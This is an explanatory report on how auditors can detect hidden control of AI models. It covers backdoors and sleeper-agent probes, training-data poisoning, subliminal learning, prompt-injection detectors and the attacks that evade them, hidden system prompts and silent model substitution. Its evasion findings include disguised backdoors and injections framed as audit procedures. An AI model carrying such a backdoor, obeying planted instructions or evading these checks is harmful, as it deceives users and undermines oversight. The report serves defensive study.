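Some prompt group will rank first even if the model is clean. The groups act as controls for one another, since a group about grief should not stand out in a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. But the study did not run a set of harmlessly fine-tuned models through the whole procedure, so it gives no false positive rate. The researchers also specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, so the pool was not completely blind. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include something similar.

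The results for Chinese politics show how hard it is to establish intent. Politically sensitive questions about China produced the largest mismatch of 518 groups in the released Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 2, the same questions scored below average, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't always produce the mismatch. It came from something in Qwen's later training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does not claim that anyone put it there deliberately, because the comparison can't separate a planted behaviour from other effects of that training.

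The choice of clean model matters too. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Those scores were still better than chance, but few or none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. All the suspect models were also fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

A broad loyalty would be a more serious problem, because the method relies on the hidden behaviour being absent from the harmless prompts. If an assistant favours Alder whenever kitchens come up, and people often ask about kitchens, the clean model will learn to copy the favouritism and the mismatch will disappear.

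Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to evade it. They tried six versions of this attack, all on the Harry Potter backdoor. The original backdoor worked every time, but the disguised versions worked between 13% and 48% of the time. They concluded that hiding from the method damages the backdoor, but described the test as preliminary.

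Even on these figures, the method would be an incomplete defence. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th across the six versions, and was outside the top ten in five of them. In the version that worked 48% of the time, it ranked 31st, and a controller who only wanted to sell more of a product might be satisfied with that success rate.

### Probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe looks for one particular difference inside a single model. Anthropic published a well-known example in 2024, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent in this sense is a model with a harmful backdoor. The researchers gave the model pairs of short exchanges in which it answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then calculated

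direction = average activation for "yes" − average activation for "no"

and measured how far the model's activations pointed in this direction when it received other prompts. The probe separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although the researchers had not used the trigger to build it.

Anthropic suspected that the signal was so strong partly because of how it had inserted the backdoors. Nobody knew whether a model that became deceptive another way would produce the same signal. A question about danger may also be the wrong one for detecting a hidden controller, who might only want the model to do something harmless, such as recommend a particular kettle.

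In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a direction to switch off backdoors. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, open models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, and whoever altered them could have added a backdoor at the same time. The researchers built a direction from Anthropic's six questions and used it to steer 16 backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions.

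This tested removal, not detection, and a probe can still be good at detecting a backdoor even if steering along its direction has no effect. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't usually know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

Other researchers have had more success with removal. Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (2026), traced backdoors to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the attacks' success rate by over 90%. The researchers already knew how to trigger these backdoors, whereas an auditor would have to find a backdoor before checking whether disabling heads had worked.

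A direction may also have more than one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) created one steering direction that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. An auditor who gives a direction a name such as "deception" should therefore test it at several strengths before relying on the name.

### Features that recognise a trigger but don't control the behaviour

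In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) measured detection and control separately in Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with a specific set of three Latin-sounding words, the model continues in French. A different set of three words makes it continue in German.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active after the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by

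F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature near the end of the model caught 95% of triggered prompts (its recall), but only 19% of its alarms were correct (its precision), which gives an F1 of 0.32. It signaled that the model was about to write French, whatever the reason.

They then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They switched features off in prompts with the trigger, and turned them up in prompts without it. In the French experiments on the model with 8 billion weights, two autoencoders at the same depth gave very different results:

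| Where the features were | Best F1 | Effect of switching features off | French after turning a feature up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | No reduction in French | 1% of clean prompts |
| Residual stream | 0.999 | French fell from 82% to 3% | 89% of clean prompts |

The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of the model adds its results. The attention feature detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on what the model did next. An auditor could use it to flag inputs that contain the trigger, but removing it would not disable the backdoor.

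Stopping the behaviour was also easier than producing it. In one experiment, switching off the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced German from 92% to zero, but turning up features at the same depth produced no German on clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model saw very little German in pretraining.

The researchers had several advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew the triggers, and for the strongest results they added extra triggered examples to the text used to train the autoencoders. When they left the triggers out of that text, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know them, the autoencoders still found features that could switch the output on clean prompts to French 91% of the time and German 93% of the time.

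However, inserting these autoencoders into the model stopped most of the triggered French and all of the triggered German before anyone switched off a feature. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the features belonged to the backdoor or were the ones the model uses to write French and German. They concluded that tracing the path from the trigger to the behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

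## Can the training data reveal the interference?

If someone planted a backdoor through the training data, the examples containing its trigger may still be in the developer's files. A developer can check the data before paying for a training run. Unlike the model's weights, the data may also include a record of who supplied it, such as a web address or a contractor's name. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, so the defender can adapt the inspection afterwards.

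### A few hundred documents among millions

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. No attack with 100 documents succeeded, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

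The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so

share = (250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the clean documents were about the same length, there were roughly 155 million documents in total. The chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one of the 250 is

P = 1 − (1 − 250 / 155,000,000)ⁿ

If about 1.6 in every million training documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.16% chance of including one, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 1.6% chance. An auditor would need to read about 430,000 documents for an even chance of seeing one. At a minute each, that would take more than three years of full-time work.

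These figures are for a simple behaviour, and a subtle preference for Alder kettles might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive later fine-tuning, and in a smaller experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened one. Even so, reading a random sample is not enough, and software has to check all the training data.

### Having a model read the data

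The simplest software is another language model that reads each example and rates how suspicious it looks, as Lamerton and Roger's monitor did. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on several known attacks. The filter used GPT-5.1-mini, which read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched one. It caught all the examples containing the planted word "BadMagick". But it also flagged 7.8% of a clean data set, a rate that would produce about 4,000 false alarms in 52,000 examples.

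A check that needed much less computation did just as well on "BadMagick". It compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in a reference collection, then flagged examples containing unusually frequent words. But it caught none of the poison in a set of examples about Israeli dishes, while a judge given a description of the attack caught all of it.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents may not be enough, because an attacker could get 250 through by publishing 250,000. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that would be only about 0.0003% of the data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, which may not be true. It also ignores false alarms, which matter because a filter that throws away a lot of good text makes the model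 worse.

### Looking for statistical outliers

Training on an example changes the weights slightly. Software can calculate the direction of that change, called the gradient, without making it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GradSentry* that poisoned examples tend to pull the weights in more directions at once than clean ones. Their explanation is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one also trains it to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

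Their method finds the 16 strongest directions in part of each gradient and converts their strengths into shares that add up to 1. It then calculates the entropy of these shares, as Microsoft's scanner does for next-token probabilities, and divides it by log 16. The score is 0 if only one direction has any strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The method flags examples with high scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with four sets of questions and four types of trigger. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and models trained on the remaining data never gave the attacker's answer. However, on one question set, only 54% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Since a tenth of the data was poisoned, the method wrongly flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. An older method, GraCeFul, flagged almost no clean examples in the same set but missed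 about a tenth of the poisoned ones.

The new method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a model of 7 billion weights, so a million examples would take between 6 and 14 hours. Reviewing the results could take much longer. If the false positive rate stayed at 9%, an auditor checking the 155 million documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models would have to pick out 250 poisoned ones from about 14 million false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested only data in which at least 1% of the examples were poisoned, over 6,000 times the share in those documents. The attacks in their tests were also crude, since every poisoned answer told the user to click on a malicious link.

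### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

An auditor who already has a suspicious answer, such as an unprompted sales pitch for Alder, can ask which training examples produced it. This is called data attribution. The direct test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but that requires a whole training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

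influence = (gradient of the answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example)

H describes how the slope of the model's error changes as its weights change. Without H, the formula measures whether training on the example would move the weights in the same direction as training on the suspicious answer. For a large model, H is far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

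*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several attribution methods on a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on science questions. A planted trigger made the model give a wrong answer, but only in certain contexts. The training data also included harmless examples with the same trigger in other contexts, so a method couldn't succeed just by finding the trigger. The best method, TracIn, compares gradients at several points saved during training. Of the 5% of examples it ranked highest, 94.7% were poisoned, and almost none were the harmless lookalikes. Retraining without its top 10% cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, which is good evidence that those examples had caused the backdoor.

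TracIn did this well only when Li and colleagues measured the model's score for the answer. When they measured its error over the whole response, including the explanation, the figure fell from 94.7% to 57%. Three other gradient methods never got above 32%. In a real investigation, the auditor would not have a list of the poisoned examples to check which approach worked.

The calculation is now fast enough for large fine-tuning sets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end AI chips by using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. Starting from the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, they used the method to distinguish 6,000 insecure pieces of code from 6,000 similar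 but secure ones. The ROC-AUC was 0.865 on a Mistral model but only 0.604 on a Qwen model (guessing would give 0.5). Even a weak link is useful, because a person reading the code would have had no reason to connect it with those answers, but 0.604 is far too low to blame any particular example for them.

A high influence score can also be misleading. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew which sentences the models had learned it from. The examples with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. An auditor should therefore read the examples and, if possible, retrain without them before drawing a conclusion.

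### Records of who supplied and changed the data

Provenance records, which document where data came from and who changed it, can sometimes identify the person who added an example, which none of the methods above can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and date of each pretraining document, the model that wrote any synthetic text, and every later edit or filter. Developers can make tampering detectable by calculating a hash of each file (a short code that changes if even one character is altered) and signing it with a cryptographic key. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest using storage that nobody can overwrite and requiring more than one person to approve changes. Developers can also test a filter by planting known bad samples. If one gets through, someone may have sabotaged the filter.

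A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the contents were written honestly. The record would have an accurate web address and date even for a site full of fake kettle reviews, or of propaganda aimed at training data. It is more useful against an insider, whose additions should appear under their own account, but only if someone else keeps the log, as the dispute over Harry Price's photograph showed.

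These measures are proposals, and they do not sort clean documents from poisoned ones, so they have no detection rate to compare with a filter's. They mainly require extra work and storage, and Banerjee and Aarne think the extra work discourages companies from adopting them. A complete record would also include a copy of the model after every training step. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would fill 2.6 petabytes.

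### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data can reveal a planted preference only if the preference leaves visible signs there. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes responds that it loves cats too.

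This normally requires the teacher and student to start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's. A model that started with different weights may not connect the same patterns of numbers with cats.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference for an animal even when the two did not start as the same model. In one family of small models, 97% of students that started as the same model as the teacher showed a stronger preference than any student in a matched control group, whose teacher had no preference. The typical increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining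 data both differed from the teacher's, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared if the system prompt changed between training and testing. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, many more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack. An outsider would struggle to get that many into a company's fine-tuning data, but a company that trains new models on text from its older ones could include that many by accident. That risk is a good reason to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data.

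Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, have since developed one that works before anyone trains a student. It looks for the system prompt s that would have made the original model most likely to write the suspect data, by minimising

loss = average over the data of −log P(answer | question, s)

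Software first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the prompt, then has the model put it into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. In the main test, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven established methods never named it, and an eighth named it 7 times. When the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, the recovered prompts began to name the animal at about the same concentration that began to affect students. In a separate test on ordinary preference data, the method almost always returned bland prompts, so it does not seem to find a hidden trait in every dataset. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its activations instead of a prompt.

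*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes copies of one model on several data sets from the same teacher, then looks for the weight change that varies least between copies. A hidden trait should affect every copy in much the same way, while skills depend on the task. The method recovered the teachers' hidden traits, which were favourite animals, without the researchers specifying what to look for. But it always finds some weight change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the auditor has to amplify that change and see whether the model behaves differently.

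These are encouraging results on simple preferences, but Draganov and colleagues have shown that poisoned data can survive current filters.

### What a clean review supports

A clean review is good evidence against poison that is both plentiful and easy to recognise. How strongly it counts against rarer or subtler poison depends on the sample size and on how well the checks detect that poison. If an auditor who would recognise any poisoned document reads 10,000 random documents and finds none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are poisoned. In a dataset of 155 million documents, about 46,000 could still be poisoned, nearly 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

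The review also covers only the data that someone recorded. An engineer could fine-tune the finished model on a private file of kettle conversations, or edit its weights directly, and the official training set would show no sign of either change. In principle, an auditor could repeat the training with the recorded data and check whether it produces the same weights. But Banerjee and Aarne note that the same data does not produce exactly the same weights twice, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. They call for research into training runs that others can reproduce exactly. Until that is possible, an auditor who suspects a direct change has to examine the model itself. Examining the model will not reveal a line in the system prompt, which leaves no trace in the training data or the weights.

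## How can an auditor tell that hidden instructions are steering the model now?

A hidden party can steer a model by putting instructions in what it reads, such as a web page, an email or the operator's system prompt, without changing the model itself. These instructions stop working as soon as someone deletes them, so the auditor has to examine a particular conversation, either while it is happening or from a complete record.

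### Why a model can't reliably tell material from instructions

Ordinary software separates commands from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. Developers label each part of the stream as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool such as web search. They train the model to treat web pages as information and never as orders. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider such labels useful but not a hard security boundary.

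Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels matter inside a model. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a linear probe to recognise the label from the model's activations. They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. The probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user's label. The model apparently went by the style of the text and ignored the label.

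A model can therefore treat an instruction in a web page as having the user's authority if it sounds like the user. Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent, which is a model that can act through software tools. They made 1,000 attempts to get the agent to send out private data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when it measured the most.

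### Classifiers that read the incoming text

The simplest detector is a classifier that reads each page or email before the assistant does and marks it as clean or suspicious. It needs no access to the assistant's weights. But instructions can take almost any form, so a classifier that has learned to spot "ignore previous instructions" may miss one that looks like routine office work. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction that got past one filter by presenting the theft of a company's messages as part of an audit procedure.

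Results also vary widely between test sets. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Prompt Guard classifier in *Get my drift?*. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.974 on their main test set but only 0.728 on a harder one with longer documents, code and several languages.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tested two other classifiers on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. One, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, raised false alarms on 61.86% of harmless tasks. The other was GPT-4o, asked whether the text contained malicious instructions, which raised no false alarms but missed at least a fifth of the attacks.

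### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test checks whether a suspect text can distract a model from a simple job. The auditor picks a random string, such as DGDSGHN, and tells a separate "detection model" to repeat it once and ignore whatever follows. The suspect text comes next. If the string is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably diverted the model:

contaminated if key ∉ output(test instruction + suspect text)

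The attacker may know the test's wording but not the key, so the planted text cannot supply the right answer. The two-picture test of facilitated communication withheld information for the same reason.

An ordinary model sometimes resists the planted instruction and passes the test anyway. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be unusually easy to hijack, which is safe because it does no real work. They compared DataSentinel with six other detectors on seven kinds of text task. These are the results for DataSentinel and three of the others, with the misses counted on attacks that a computer had optimised:

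| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model whether the text contains instructions | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Prompt Guard | 60–100% | 0% |
| Known-answer test with an ordinary model | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Prompt Guard missed no attacks, largely because it flagged nearly every input. DataSentinel missed at most 7% across all the existing attacks Liu and colleagues tried. A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

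DataSentinel missed 87% of the attacks designed to evade it when the user asked whether a review was positive or negative and the attacker wanted to change the answer. The attacker only had to make the model do its existing task wrongly, not give it a new one. A fake kettle review works the same way, so a known-answer test has little chance of catching it.

### Comparing activations before and after reading

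An auditor with white-box access can look for the moment when the model's idea of its task changes. TaskTracker, the tool that Abdelnabi and colleagues built, records the activations at the last token twice and subtracts:

change = activations after request and text − activations after request alone

Reading a clean document also changes the activations, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish that change from the one that follows a planted instruction. They used only harmless planted instructions for training, such as trivia questions, then tested the classifier on malicious requests and other kinds of attack that were not in the training set.

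TaskTracker's ROC-AUC was at least 0.99 on all six models tested when it used the best layers. On the harder collection, on which Prompt Guard had failed, it scored 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial classifier trained on similar data. Retraining TaskTracker on such data raised its score to 0.989. It could also distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a passage that only mentioned the same question, when it used the deeper layers.

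However, the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model obeyed the instruction. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones when it scores detectors. Of its 2,000 attacks on each model, 800 succeeded against a Qwen model and 569 against a Gemma model. Such an alarm is good evidence that the text contains an instruction, but the auditor still has to find out whether it changed what the model did.

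### Running the task again without the user's request

If an assistant acts because the user asked it to, the action should disappear when the request does. MELON uses this to catch planted instructions just before they take effect:

1. The software pauses when the assistant proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. It gathers everything the assistant's tools have returned so far, including any web pages and messages.
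3. It gives this material to the same model with a neutral request, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
4. It compares the actions from the two runs. A close match raises the alarm, because the action no longer depends on what the user wanted.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with GPT-4o on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, each with four styles of attack. On average, 16.06% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. The success rate of the most effective style fell from 51.03% to 0.95%. However, the assistant completed only 68% of ordinary tasks with MELON, compared with 80% without it.

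MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. In all nine cases, the user had told the assistant to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider this a real risk, but an auditor would still have to distinguish it from secret steering, because the user chose to hand over control.

In 48 of 66 successful attacks that MELON missed on three models, the attacker wanted the assistant to write something, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON can miss these attacks because it compares only actions.

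### Removing one source at a time

Masking the request can show that an action came from outside material, but not which source it came from. To identify the source, the auditor can remove each one in turn.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise two unread messages: a note from a colleague and a newsletter. The assistant writes the summary, then forwards a salary file to an address outside the company. The auditor restores the conversation to just before the assistant forwarded the file and reruns that step several times, leaving out a different source each time.

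Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure the influence of a source X by

influence = log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except X)

They also divide by the length of the command, so that long and short commands are comparable. With invented probabilities, and without that last step, the results might be:

| Source removed | Probability of forwarding the file | Influence |
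|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| System prompt | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| User's request | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Dana's note | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Newsletter | 0.001 | 6.80 |

At its simplest setting, the method flags any outside source that has more influence than the user's request. Here it flags the newsletter, so the auditor should read the newsletter's raw text, including anything in white letters. Kim and colleagues calculate the probabilities with a smaller stand-in model, partly because some commercial services do not provide probabilities. An auditor without a stand-in could run each version many times and count how often the assistant forwards the file.

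Other results would suggest other causes:

| What stops the forwarding | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Removing only the user's request | The user asked for it | Check the wording of the request |
| Removing only the system prompt | The operator's instructions caused it | Compare the prompt with earlier versions |
| Removing either the request or one email | The user delegated the decision, or the email supplied a necessary detail | Check what the user authorised |
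| No single removal | Two sources carry the same instruction, the list of sources is incomplete, or the model itself has learned the behaviour | Remove sources in pairs, then try a clean model |

Kim and colleagues trust the system prompt and don't test it, but an auditor looking for a hidden controller should test it too. The auditor should also check the assistant's notes, because an assistant that has already written "I need to forward the salaries file" may do so even after the newsletter is removed. For this reason, when Kim and colleagues clean a suspicious source, they also blank out the reasoning that came after it.

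Removing a source can mislead the auditor when the task depends on it. Removing the salaries file would also stop the forwarding, because there would be nothing to send. He et al. avoid this problem by rewording the outside text to weaken its instructions while keeping the facts. Their software turns anything resembling a computer command into ordinary prose, changes "You should send the report" to a statement that the text recommends sending it, and tones down claims that an action is necessary. If the assistant no longer proposes the same action after reading this version, the software blocks the action.

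AttriGuard stopped every attack with fixed wording in tests on four models, using about twice the usual amount of computation. Published detectors do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In He and colleagues' own test, such attackers succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 and between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against the other leading defences.

He et al. excluded attacks that aim only to change what the assistant writes, but an auditor can still investigate those by hand. If the assistant recommends Alder in 31 of 40 answers with a certain review present and in 12 of 40 without it, the review is influencing the answers. An honest, enthusiastic review could have the same effect, so the auditor would have to find an instruction in the text before calling it an injection.

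### How often do injections still succeed?

The success rate of known attacks helps an auditor judge how plausible an injection is as an explanation. In 2026 the rate depended heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker could try. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for GPT-5.6. All the figures came from the developers' system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

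| Model | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% |
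| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Instructions hidden in material that agents processed, OpenAI's test environments | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have worked within ten attempts. The actual figure was still below 79% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browsing scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

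In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. These improvements make a hidden instruction a less likely explanation when a recent model acts strangely in a well-tested setting, but they are little evidence of how safe a small business is when it runs an older model with its own email software.

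### When the operator changes the instructions

The model is supposed to follow the system prompt, so an operator can steer it without hiding the instructions from it. The detectors above check outside material for instructions and would normally not flag a new line in the system prompt telling the assistant to favour Alder. That line would affect every user at once, as changes to Grok's system prompt did.

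An outside auditor can look for hidden instructions by asking the model the same questions every day and watching for a sudden shift in its answers. If the developer also offers the model without the operator's prompt, the auditor can ask that version the same questions and compare the answers. A difference suggests that the operator has added something, though the addition could be harmless. For example, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its own site improved the way Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

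Published prompts make the comparison easier. Breunig (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 line by line in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. One change relaxed the rules on bullet points. The same comparison would reveal a new sentence about kettles if both texts were complete.

A published system prompt may not include all the instructions a model receives. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), reported that Anthropic published a prompt of 31,881 characters for Fable 5.2, and that on the same day a hacker known as Pliny released 953,659 characters he had extracted from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These figures exaggerate the gap, because about 330,000 of the extracted characters describe 128 tools and the text came from one particular product. Even so, someone who read only the published prompt would have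 missed most of what the model received in Claude Code. An extracted prompt may also contain mistakes if the model produced it.

A fixed prompt may also omit changes that the operator makes to individual requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in the system card that it would limit the model's help with developing advanced AI models and that users would not see these limits, according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, lists prompt modification among the methods and puts the affected share of traffic at about 0.03%. Anthropic later apologised and removed the hidden limits, according to besthub.dev's *How Hackers Cracked Claude Fable 5's Safety Guard*. Anthropic was not a fully hidden controller, because it had disclosed the general policy, but a user who got a poor answer could not have told whether the limits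 were responsible.

### What records can establish afterwards

The most useful record is the complete text the model received, saved just before the model processed it. It should include the system prompt, the user's message, every retrieved page or email with its source and time, and the assistant's actions. It should also identify the model version and settings. Because this record contains the kettle review's text and not just its address, an auditor can repeat the source-removal test months later, even if someone has since deleted the white text from the page.

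A version hash can show when a prompt changed without revealing its text. The operator calculates a hash of the system prompt and attaches it to each answer, or deposits it with an outside body. In a dispute, the operator hands over the prompt and the auditor recalculates the hash. A match shows that the operator committed to exactly this text at the time. Many prompts include the date or the user's name, which would change the hash constantly, so the operator should hash the fixed text separately from those details.

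Suppose the hash on a shopping assistant's answers changed on 9 March, and the assistant began recommending Alder more often that evening. The operator's change log shows that someone edited the prompt from an employee's account at 4:10 pm. The auditor puts the same forty questions to the same model with each version of the prompt, and the model names Alder 9 times with the old version and 31 times with the new one. This would be strong evidence that the edit caused the shift, but the log doesn't show whether the employee or someone else was using the account.

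As with records of training data, someone other than the operator should hold copies of the log. Even then, the operator could hide a prompt edit by publishing the hash of the old prompt while running the new one, or by leaving an entry out of the log.

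## Is the audited model, or any model at all, behind the service?

An operator who can swap a prompt can also swap the whole model, a practice called silent substitution. The auditor might then examine a neutral assistant that no customer uses. A provider could also fine-tune the audited model after the audit, or pay people to do work that it sells as automated.

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send text and receive an answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the auditor's task as deciding whether those answers follow the advertised model's probabilities, even if the provider takes countermeasures. Providers can save money by cheating, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists smaller models, compressed weights and stored answers to similar questions among the methods. A hidden controller could also substitute a different model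 or stored answers.

### Comparing the answers with a reference copy

If the auditor has a trusted copy of the advertised model, they can send the same prompts to the copy and the service. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, because the software picks tokens partly at random. The auditor therefore has to test whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

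Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a two-sample test. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by the share of positions at which both have the same token. If tokens were whole words, "Boil the water first" and "Boil the kettle first" would score 0.75. The distance between the two sets is

distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

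Suppose the averages are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.22. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.20. For identical models, all three averages should be about the same and the distance close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.20, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups and recalculate the distance. If only 4 in 1,000 shuffles give a distance that large, chance is a poor explanation.

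The test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, at a false positive rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a version of Meta's Llama offered by one of nine companies, against the published weights. Eleven endpoints differed, one of them by about as much as a different company's model did. Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

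Compressing a model's weights to make it cheaper to run can also make it fail the test, so a failed test doesn't show that anyone is steering the answers.

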